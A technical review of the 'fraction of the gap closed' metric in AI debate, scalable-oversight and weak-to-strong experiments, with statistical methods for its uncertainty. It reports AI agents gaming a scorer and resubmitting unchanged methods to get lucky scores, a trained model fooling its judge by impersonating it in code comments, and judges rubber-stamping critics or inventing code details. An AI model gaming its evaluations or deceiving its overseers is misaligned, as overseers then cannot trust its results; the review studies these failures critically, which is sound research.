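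The floor also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to be sceptical of the solution's author and to work through an example. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's answer-only score on code rose from 0.661 to 0.746, while its debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.847. The gain from debate shrank from 17.2 points to 10.1. The fraction of the gap closed changed little, from 0.88 to 0.92 (calculated here in macro-F1, with a critic score of 0.856), because debate left the judge close to the critic under both prompts. The fraction does not show that changing the instructions, without any critic, raised the judge's score by nearly half as much as debate originally had.

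### Copying the critic or checking it

A judge can score exactly 1 by copying every verdict of the critic, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the judge checked any claims. The Gemini and Opus judges scored above 1, which copying alone cannot produce, but they beat the critic by only about one and three puzzles, respectively. If the floor is the better of the two solo scores, as in the chatbot studies, debate added almost nothing in these pairs, and the larger Qwen judge fell 1.5 points short of it. Someone who could use the critic's verdict directly would have done about as well without the judge.

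Still, a judge that can verify claims may outperform its critic, because it can keep the critic's good objections and discard the bad ones. In one logic debate, the critic raised a sound objection to a wrong grid and then dropped the objection. The judge, Opus 4.5, went back to it, checked it against all five worked examples and rejected the grid.

In a code debate, the critic pointed out that a program accepted some impossible inputs. The larger Qwen judge traced the program on a small input that neither debater had tried and found that it gave a wrong result. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B dismissed a critic's warning that a program failed on an input of zero. It cited a special case for zero that the code did not contain, and gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

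Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Claude Opus reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked anything itself. With full debate, judges in the successful pairs had done so in 91% to 100% of cases. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, and for the smallest judge it fell from 67% to 53%. Nobody compared these reviews with human ratings.

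A judge's checking on correct verdicts is also weak evidence that it can resist a bad critic. The post reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. It concludes that the judge was probably "rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's emphasis on verification. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge would also find hard, so question difficulty may explain some of the drop. The experiment had five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show whether a better critic or a more careful judge matters more.

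A single critique gave the judges most of the benefit. When they saw only the solution and the critic's opening, the fractions of the gap closed in the successful pairs were 1.00, 1.12 and 0.94, compared with 1.06, 1.17 and 0.86 for full debate (calculated here). Judges reached the same verdict in both formats on 94% to 99% of questions. For the Gemini pair, the shorter format cost about $0.13 per puzzle instead of $0.49. In the two Qwen pairs, replacing the critic with a second model that wrote and defended its own solution did not work, so the benefit apparently did not come just from more text or more computing power.

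### Floors lowered by false beliefs

Researchers can also create room for improvement by making the judge worse. Carro and colleagues did this with AI judges that already knew most of the answers. They gave each judge a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the other half. For example, a judge might be falsely told that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and then have to choose between two statements about US policy towards them.

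The fractions here (calculated from the published accuracies) have a perfect score as the ceiling.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Fraction | With induced beliefs | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 0.43 | 52.52% → 53.79% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | −0.06 | 50.25% → 60.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | −0.11 | 53.79% → 60.86% | 0.15 |
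| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.4% | 0.37 | 51.51% → 52.52% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | −0.43 | 52.27% → 50.75% | −0.03 |

Gemini 3 Flash's three-point gain was not statistically significant, but it closed 0.43 of the gap because the model started so close to the ceiling. Of the five judges without induced beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Inducing beliefs lowered the judges' starting scores, which left room for larger gains, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then improved significantly, by ten and seven points.

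Debate may have produced these gains only by undoing some of the damage from the false beliefs the researchers had given the two models, not by teaching them anything new. Both models had scored far higher before they were given those beliefs, so a more informative ceiling is the same model's accuracy without them. Against that ceiling, debate recovered 0.24 of the accuracy Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost and 0.22 of the accuracy GPT-4o had lost (calculated here). Even this recovery may partly reflect obedience, because the researchers instructed the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

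The averages near 50% also combine two very different groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time when given a true belief and 13.1% when given a false one. Debate raised the first score to 93.4% and lowered the second to 8.1%, moving both groups further towards what they had been told. These changes partly cancel out in the overall fraction of −0.03, which makes debate look as if it had almost no effect.

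### Whether judge accuracy is the right target

All of these fractions rate an oversight method by how much more accurate it makes the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong target for alignment. They say a method should reward an AI system more for telling the truth than for lying, and that judge accuracy can be high even when the method fails to do this.

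Their example is a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. The judge would be just as accurate without exercising any oversight. The fraction of the gap closed would be above 0.80 (calculated here, with a floor of 50% and a perfect score as the ceiling), but the judge would also believe a later model that chose to lie.

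Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the *agent score difference* instead:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that it gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is 0 and an AI scores the same whether it lies or tells the truth. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. This judge sides with the AI every time, so with a consultant who must lie in half of the runs, its accuracy would be no better than guessing, even though the AI scores higher when it argues for the truth.

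A small test with 100 school mathematics problems used GPT-4o mini as the judge and a version of the measure based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. The judge scored 1.235 with no help, 1.37 to 1.42 with debate and only 0.28 to 0.37 with consultancy. The formula for the fraction also works with this score, so someone who accepts the objection to accuracy can still report a fraction. The best debate format closed 0.25 of the gap between the unassisted 1.235 and the maximum of 2 (calculated here).

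The objection makes no difference when two identical debaters argue for opposite answers at the same time. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater is honest, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is equivalent to the judge's score in this case. The objection is strongest against comparisons between debate and consultancy, and against tests in which the AI is nearly always right.

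For accuracy-based fractions, the best reply is to include enough wrong answers that a judge who always trusts the stronger model scores poorly. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models' solutions were wrong 26% to 40% of the time. A judge that always believed Gemini 3.1 Pro would be right on 62.5% of the puzzles, below the 75.8% that Gemini 3 Flash achieved when it saw only the answer. The fraction would be −0.89 with the critic as the ceiling (calculated here). A judge with the same blind trust would also score below the answer-only floor in the other four pairs. But the wrong answers in these tests are honest mistakes, and a model trying to deceive the judge might produce more convincing ones.

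Researchers can also test the incentive directly by training a model on the judge's verdicts and measuring whether its answers become more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The floor was the best accuracy of a model trained on the unassisted judge's verdicts (72.6%), and the ceiling was that of a model trained with correct answers (77.3%). A model trained with a critic as well as the judge scored 74.7%. Kenton and colleagues report that this recovered 45% of the performance gap, and call the absolute gain of about two points small.

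They think the effect on the judge matters more. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing, to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Without a critic, this correlation fell during training as the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing comments that impersonated it. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, but only if the critic had a word limit. Critics without one wrote at great length and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution. Kenton and colleagues also found that a second reply from the solution's author helped when they weakened the judge, so the finding that one critique is enough may not hold for training with weaker judges.

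The 45% figure compares each method at its peak accuracy, which favors the baseline. The baseline's accuracy declined after its peak, while accuracy with debate stayed near its peak, and a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop.

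## The fraction as a score that AI agents optimise

In most of the studies, researchers calculated the fraction after their experiment was over. In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents tried one training method after another to make a fraction as high as possible. A search like this finds good methods, but it also favours methods that scored well by chance, so the highest fraction tends to be too high.

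### Nine agents and two Qwen models

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The team chose this pair because the strong model was substantially better, the weak one still beat guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

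On all three tasks, the models chose between two options. On the chat task they predicted which of two replies people prefer, and on the mathematics and coding tasks they judged whether a solution was correct. Half of the testing used questions that were harder than the training data or came from a different source. The agents searched for methods only on the chat task, because it was the hardest to game, and the team kept the other two tasks for later tests.

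Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours in total across all of them, for about $18,000. Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and they shared their findings and code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without these suggestions made less progress but still reached almost three times the human score. The comparison favours the agents, since they could invent methods and put in far more hours.

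Both accounts give PGRs without the accuracies behind them, so readers can't convert the fractions into percentage points or tell how large a lead "substantially better" describes. If the gap between teacher and ceiling was 20 points, the agents beat the humans by 14.8 points and finished 0.6 points below the ceiling. If the gap was five points, they beat the humans by 3.7 points and finished 0.15 points below the ceiling (both cases calculated here).

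### What a PGR of 0.97 establishes

The improvement over 0.23 is probably not a fluke, because several quite different methods scored well. One of the simplest trained the student first on the half of the examples the weak teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. It reached 0.68, and others reached 0.75, 0.78 and 0.93.

The exact value of 0.97 is less trustworthy. The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods rather than to measure the final one. They found that limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

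In the most extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, or seeds, kept the one with the highest score and used it to train the next generation. Some of that model's advantage may be real, since some seeds produce better models. But the agent could identify it only from a score based on correct answers. Burns and colleagues objected to stopping training when true accuracy peaks, and the same objection applies here. Agents also gamed the scorer in ways that bypassed the weak supervision altogether, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

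A score of 0.97 means the agents produced a model that did almost as well on this test set as one trained on correct labels. The same method would probably score lower on fresh chat questions, and the result doesn't show whether it works on other tasks or models.

The team tested this by applying two of the best methods to the other tasks, adjusting only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned coding result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which are much worse for code.

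Anthropic also used its production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each example and combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the strong model's opinion properly, because they only asked it for a one-token choice between A and B.

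### Ten alignment failures and a geometric mean

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents working to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models. These include sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, and reward hacking, where it exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. A later revision is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

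Chen and colleagues report a *closed fraction*, the fraction of the gap closed when the floor is the model's score before the agents train it and the ceiling is a perfect score. Their experiment has no novice judge or weak teacher, although language models grade some of the benchmarks.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents then saw what fraction of the gap the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, but they never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, so every gap was at least a tenth of the scale.

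| Alignment failure | Best overall closed fraction |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 |
| Deception | 0.82 |
| Prompt injection | 0.79 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.67 |
| Social bias | 0.60 |
| Privacy violation | 0.57 |
| Power seeking | 0.41 |
| Hallucination | 0.40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 |

Each overall score is the *geometric mean* of the closed fractions on that failure's benchmarks. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. Chen and colleagues chose it over the ordinary average to reward methods that improve every benchmark, since a single fraction of 0 makes the score 0. A negative fraction also sets the score to 0 by rule, because two negative fractions would otherwise multiply to a positive number.

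One of their side experiments shows what the rule prevents. Agents working on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, saw their score on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 0.71 of the gap on that benchmark, but −0.12 and 0.02 on two others. The ordinary average of the three is 0.20 (calculated here), which looks like modest progress, but the geometric mean gives zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark. That may be too strong, because their chart also shows the method closing 0.69 of the gap on InjecAgent, a fourth benchmark that the agents had not optimised for.

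The sycophancy score is also low partly because it is a geometric mean. The best method closed 0.68 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.33 on another. Its overall score of 0.26 implies that it closed less than 0.10 on the third, and the ordinary average would have been about 0.36 (both calculated here).

The drawback is that the weakest benchmark can strongly affect the overall score. If a method closes 0.01 of the gap on one of three benchmarks, raising that to 0.08 doubles the overall score, whatever the other two fractions are. A change of that size could easily be noise. The benchmarks averaged around 200 questions, and for a model that answers 60% correctly, the typical random error is about 0.09 of the gap to a perfect score (calculated here).

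The more benchmarks there are, the more likely it is that at least one won't improve. Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten failures at once in larger models. The untrained models already behaved well on most of them, and the zero rule would have hidden real gains on the others. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share that had improved. A method that closes 0.50 of the gap on one failure and none of it on the other nine scores 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.05.

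However the benchmark results are averaged, the score cannot penalise harm that the benchmarks do not measure. In the joint search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 0.48 but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had added a check for such refusals and rejected that method, and the best method that passed scored 0.22. In the main experiment they also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but at their sample sizes this check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. The model that closed 0.96 of the gap on reward hacking lost 10 points on school mathematics, and all ten winning models got worse at following precise instructions. The revised paper therefore describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

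### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose 150 methods would each close 0.40 of the gap on average, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, meaning random error typically moves it by about that much. The highest of the 150 scores will be around 0.53 (calculated here). Real methods differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real, but its score will still tend to be too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their results, where each winner is the best of roughly 150.

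Submitting the same method repeatedly has a similar effect. Under the same assumptions, the best of ten attempts would score about 0.48 with no improvement in the method (calculated here). Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to look for cheating and confirmed it for 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. Excluding them removes the deliberate resubmissions, but the highest of 150 scores obtained without cheating still depends partly on luck.

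Results also varied a good deal between whole searches. After 150 methods, the best sycophancy score was 0.23 in the main run and 0.29 in a run that had a literature survey prepared in advance instead of internet access. Removing internet access presumably did not cause the higher score. Chen and colleagues report that repeating a run under the same conditions can shift the result by more than this difference.

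To find out whether the gains were real, they tested each failure on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The method with the highest overall score beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and, unlike the April team, ran a final test that played no part in the choice. This test was Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

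These tests confirm that training helped, but methods that closed more of the gap did not always produce safer models. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking. Lower audit scores are better.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
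| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. On deception, the lowest-ranked method had a positive closed fraction but made the model significantly worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues suggest that further gains on the benchmarks may no longer make the models safer, that the small models may already be nearly as safe as they can get, or that returns may continue but diminish. Luck could also contribute, since noise is most likely to have inflated the highest scores. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations.

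Selection also complicates the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request, the fraction was 0.67 for the agents' method and 0.10 for the human idea. But the researchers had one attempt per idea and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from each result. The scoring also made a single attempt risky, because an idea can score zero by failing to improve just one benchmark. On three failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

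### A trained ceiling and a perfect score

The ceiling in the April experiment is the score of a real model, so it is reachable, but better training can also exceed it. For example, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from a weak teacher's internal activations which of the teacher's labels are correct, and then train the student on only the most trusted labels. Their floor is the untrained student, as it was for Hase and colleagues.

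Training on filtered labels from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on general-knowledge questions from 69.1% to 75.0%, while training on true labels raised it to 74.8%. The fraction is 1.04 if the ceiling is the score from training on true labels, and 0.19 (calculated here) if the ceiling is a perfect score. Across eight pairs of models, the filtered labels were significantly better than true labels in one, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in five. Uzunoğlu and colleagues think that filtering leaves easier examples to learn from first, and that some of the official answers are not the best ones.

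General improvements in training can also bring a student closer to a trained ceiling. The agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 averaged the predictions of 16 separately trained models. Averaging usually raises accuracy whatever labels the models learned from. If the ceiling was a single model, part of the 0.93 reflects the averaging, and averaging 16 models trained on true labels would have set a higher ceiling.

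A perfect score avoids these problems because it has no measurement error and no method can exceed it. But it may be unreachable, because some benchmark answers may be wrong, AI graders make mistakes, and a two-billion-parameter model may be unable to behave perfectly however well the agents train it. The 0.26 for sycophancy could mean that the agents did poorly, or that they came close to the best this model could do in 30 minutes of training.

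One of Chen and colleagues' experiments can be scored against both kinds of ceiling. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training this early version on about 2,400 examples closed 0.65 of the gap to a perfect score in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, had closed 0.72. If the released model is used as the ceiling instead, the fraction is 0.65/0.72, or 0.90 (calculated here, assuming that both models improved on all ten failures).

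The 0.65 measures how much bad behaviour the audit still found, and the 0.90 measures how close a small training set came to Anthropic's full process. Both figures probably overstate how well the agent did, because it optimised for this audit and kept the best of about 50 attempts.

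## Why the fraction becomes unstable when the gap is small

In Le and colleagues' experiments, a gap of 0.08 points between floor and ceiling produced a PGR of 15.4. Any score based on a limited number of answers would change slightly if the researchers repeated the experiment. These differences barely affect the fraction when the gap is wide, but dividing by a narrow gap magnifies them. If the gap is narrow enough, the data no longer limit how large or small the fraction could be.

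### Where the error comes from

Call the assisted score A, the floor F and the ceiling C. The gap is D = C − F, and the fraction is R = (A − F) / D. If A comes out one point too high, so does the gain, and R rises by 1/D. If C comes out one point too high, the gap is too wide and R falls by about R/D. An error in F affects both the gain and the gap: a floor that is one point too high takes a point off each, and R falls by about (1 − R)/D. When the three scores come from independent sets of judgements, the squared effects add up:

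Var(R) ≈ [Var(A) + (1 − R)² Var(F) + R² Var(C)] / D²

Var stands for the variance, which is the square of the standard error.

The assisted score's error always counts in full. The floor's error counts most when the help has achieved little. If R is 0, it counts as much as the assisted score's error, and the ceiling's error drops out because a gain of zero is still zero when divided by any gap. If R is 1, the floor's error drops out because an assisted novice who matches the ceiling has closed the whole gap, wherever the floor lies. All three error terms are divided by D², so halving the gap doubles the standard error of the fraction.

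Medical researchers use the same ratio to measure how much of a standard drug's benefit a new drug preserves. The scale runs from the placebo group's result to the standard drug's result. Dunn, Stirrup and Glidden (2021), in *Confidence limits for the averted infections ratio*, point out that, paradoxically, the size of the placebo group seems not to matter in infection-prevention trials if the new and standard drugs work equally well. They add that the group must still be large enough to give a stable estimate.

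The formula also helps in deciding how to divide a fixed number of judgements among the groups. *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (Mielke and Munk, 2009) gives a rule of thumb for testing whether a new drug keeps at least a share Δ of the standard drug's advantage over placebo. The new-drug, standard-drug and placebo groups should be sized in the ratio 1 : Δ : (1 − Δ). When Δ is one half, half of the patients get the new drug.

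For 600 judgements and scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, this rule gives the fraction a standard error of 0.185, compared with 0.197 for equal groups. But the floor and ceiling are then estimated from fewer judgements, so the gap is only 3.9 times its standard error instead of 4.5 times (calculated here). Equal groups may be better when the gap itself is in doubt.

### Two experiments with the same fraction

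Two invented experiments each have 200 independent judgements per condition. In the first, the floor, assisted score and ceiling are 60%, 70% and 80%. In the second, they are 60%, 62.5% and 65%. The fraction is 0.50 in both.

The variance of an accuracy p based on n judgements is p(1 − p)/n. For a floor of 60%, this is 0.24/200, or 0.0012, which means a standard error of about 3.5 points. The two calculations are:

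- first experiment: [0.00105 + 0.25 × 0.00120 + 0.25 × 0.00080] / 0.20² = 0.039, so the standard error is about 0.20;
- second experiment: [0.00117 + 0.25 × 0.00120 + 0.25 × 0.00114] / 0.05² = 0.70, so the standard error is about 0.84.

The scores are almost equally precise in both experiments, so nearly all of the difference in the fraction's standard error comes from dividing by a gap a quarter as wide in the second. Reducing the second experiment's standard error to 0.20 would take about 3,500 judgements per condition.

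A standard error of 0.84 suggests a 95% range from −1.1 to 2.1, but that range is itself unreliable because the formula treats the fraction as if it changed linearly with errors, which is roughly true only when the errors are small compared with the gap. In the second experiment, the gap is 5 points and its standard error is 4.8. If researchers repeated that experiment many times, about 15% of the runs would show a gap of zero or less, which leaves the fraction undefined or reverses its sign. In about 10%, the gap would lie within one point of zero, which can make the fraction very large. For example, a gain of 2.5 points divided by a gap of half a point is 5 (all calculated here).

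Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that if the error in the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no expected value or variance, so strictly speaking there is no true standard error for the 0.84 to approximate. His simulations suggest that the approximation works well if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. It is 0.22 of the denominator in the first experiment, which meets this condition, and 0.97 in the second, which does not.

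### Fieller's intervals

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way to put an interval around a ratio without dividing by the uncertain denominator. For the fraction of the gap closed, it works by testing one candidate value r at a time. If r is the true fraction, then the true gain equals r times the true gap, so A − (1 − r)F − rC should be zero apart from random error. The 95% set contains every r for which the measured scores put this quantity within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

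[A − (1 − r)F − rC]² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(A) + (1 − r)² Var(F) + r² Var(C)]

In the first experiment, r = 0.9 gives 70 − 6 − 72 = −8 points. With a standard error of 4.1 points, that is 1.93 standard errors from zero, so 0.9 stays in the set. The result for r = 1 is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so 1 is excluded. The interval runs from 0.05 to 0.91, somewhat wider than the 0.11 to 0.89 that the variance formula gives (calculated here).

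In the second experiment, no value of r fails the test. Even r = 10 gives a mismatch of −47.5 points with a standard error of 46 points. As r grows, the mismatch and its standard error grow together, and the size of their ratio approaches the gap divided by its standard error, which is 1.03 here. The data can therefore rule out very large fractions only if the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Otherwise, the true gap could be close to zero, which would make the fraction extremely large.

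*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows this with a diagram. The gap is on the horizontal axis and the gain is on the vertical axis, so the fraction is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty. Fieller's set consists of the slopes of all lines through the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, the set is an ordinary interval. If it crosses that axis, some of the lines are nearly vertical, so their slopes have no limit. If it covers the origin, every line through the origin meets it, so the set contains every number.

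A depression trial that Mielke and Munk use as an example falls between these extremes. Remission occurred in 26 of 88 patients on placebo, 31 of 84 on the standard drug paroxetine, and 43 of 86 on the newer drug duloxetine. With placebo as the floor and paroxetine as the ceiling, the fraction is 2.78, but the gap is only 7.4 points, or 1.03 standard errors. Fieller's set excludes only the values between −1.71 and 0.88, so either duloxetine kept at least 0.88 of paroxetine's advantage over placebo, or paroxetine had no advantage over placebo (calculated here). The variance formula would give a range from −2.0 to 7.5, which includes 0 even though duloxetine clearly did better than placebo.

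Statisticians disagree about what such a trial must show before anyone looks at the ratio. Mielke and Munk report that some require the standard drug to beat placebo, while others require only that the new drug does, because a new drug should not be penalized for the standard drug's failure. The depression trial meets only the second requirement. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* sets a stricter condition, under which the standard drug must beat placebo by more than the margin by which the new drug may fall short. For a study of novice judges, the first requirement seems right if the researchers want to report a fraction, because there is no gap to close if experts are no better than unassisted novices, even when help improves the novices' judgments.

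Franz cites a proof that any method that always returns two finite confidence limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Researchers may still prefer such a method because an unbounded set looks like a failure. In one published data set that Franz re-analyses, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method put the upper limit for the ratio at 498, while the other methods put it below 10.

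### Dropping tasks with small gaps

Leaving out tasks where the gap is small or negative introduces a bias if researchers choose the tasks after seeing the scores. A measured gap may be wide partly because the floor came out too low by chance, and the same low floor makes the gain look larger.

Suppose researchers test many tasks, each with a true floor of 60%, a true ceiling of 65% and 200 judgements per condition. The help does nothing, so the true assisted score is also 60%. They keep only the tasks with a measured gap above five points, about half of them. On those tasks, the average floor will be about 58.0% and the average ceiling 66.9%, while the assisted score still averages 60%. The fraction calculated from these averages is 2.0/8.9, or 0.22, so the useless help appears to close 22% of the gap. If they drop only the tasks whose measured gap is zero or negative, the fraction is still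 0.11.

The bias goes the other way when the help is excellent. If the true assisted score is 65%, the true fraction is 1, but the tasks with a measured gap above five points give 0.79. Selecting tasks with wide measured gaps pulls the fraction towards the middle, because the chance errors that widen the gap are split about equally between the floor and the ceiling. All figures were calculated for this report.

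Some studies leave out PGRs or whole datasets after seeing the results. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, and leaves those entries blank. For one pair of models, two of the four tasks have no PGR. The paper still prints the accuracies for these tasks, but an average of the remaining PGRs would include only tasks where the gap came out positive. EleutherAI's exclusion of four saturated datasets was probably less harmful, since all three models scored nearly perfectly on them, which left little room for any effect.

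Publishing only the fractions that have finite Fieller limits can make the success rate of the published intervals arbitrarily low. Franz notes that the method's 95% success rate includes the unbounded sets, and a set that excludes no values is certain to contain the true one.

Researchers can avoid the bias by using separate data to choose the tasks. They might measure the gap on half of the questions, keep the tasks where it is wide enough, and calculate the fraction only from fresh judgements on the other half. The result then applies only to tasks with wide gaps.

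### Shared questions and repeated judges

Researchers often ask the same questions in every condition, so the three scores are not independent. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all of them, and this common error partly cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The part of the variance formula in square brackets then becomes:

Var(A) + (1 − R)² Var(F) + R² Var(C) − 2(1 − R) Cov(A, F) − 2R Cov(A, C) + 2R(1 − R) Cov(F, C)

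Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the errors in two scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.14 in the first invented experiment and from 0.84 to 0.59 in the second. The second gap is still only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so its fraction remains unstable even with shared questions (calculated here).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using this correlation whenever two AI models answer the same questions, by taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. The same method works for the gain and the gap, but not for a gap whose ceiling comes from another study with different questions.

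The error can be larger than it seems when each person makes several judgements. If ten people each make 20 judgements, the 200 results reflect only ten levels of skill. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times what it would be with 200 different people. The 200 results then carry as much information as about 69 independent judgements (calculated here). Some of this error cancels if the same people work both with and without help, but none of it does if the two groups contain different people.

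Related questions have a similar effect. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%, so no single correction fits every test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The correct values would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones (calculated here).

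Having an AI judge answer each question several times reduces the variance of its score but cannot eliminate it. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Weak-to-strong studies have a further source of error, because training the same model from a different random seed changes its score.

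One way to allow for grouping is to resample the data by computer. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole groups at random instead of single answers. When a study has both repeated judges and shared questions, researchers can resample the two together:

1. Draw judges at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the study. Some will come up twice and others not at all. Do the same with the questions.
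2. Give each judgement a weight: the number of times its judge came up multiplied by the number of times its question did.
3. Calculate the floor, assisted score and ceiling from this one draw, and from them the gain and the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and calculate the variance of the gain, the variance of the gap and their covariance across the draws.

If experts set the ceiling, the researchers draw experts and novices separately but use the same draw of questions for both. This tends to overstate the error somewhat, because it counts the randomness of individual judgements more than once.

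Fieller's test uses the three results to calculate the squared standard error for a candidate r, which is Var(gain) − 2r Cov(gain, gap) + r² Var(gap). Franz found that intervals whose limits are always finite fail when the denominator is close to zero. These include the intervals from the simpler method of calculating the fraction in every draw and taking the middle 95% of the values. He recommends either Fieller's method or a bootstrap by Hwang, which resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio and works better when the errors are not normally distributed.

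Resampling cannot make up for having too few judges. In Franz's simulations, intervals from resampling were slightly too narrow with fewer than 15 observations, and the first human sandwiching experiment reported results from only four participants per task. A statistical model with separate terms for judges and questions is an alternative. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one for groups of related questions, but warns that it assumes the same degree of similarity within every group.

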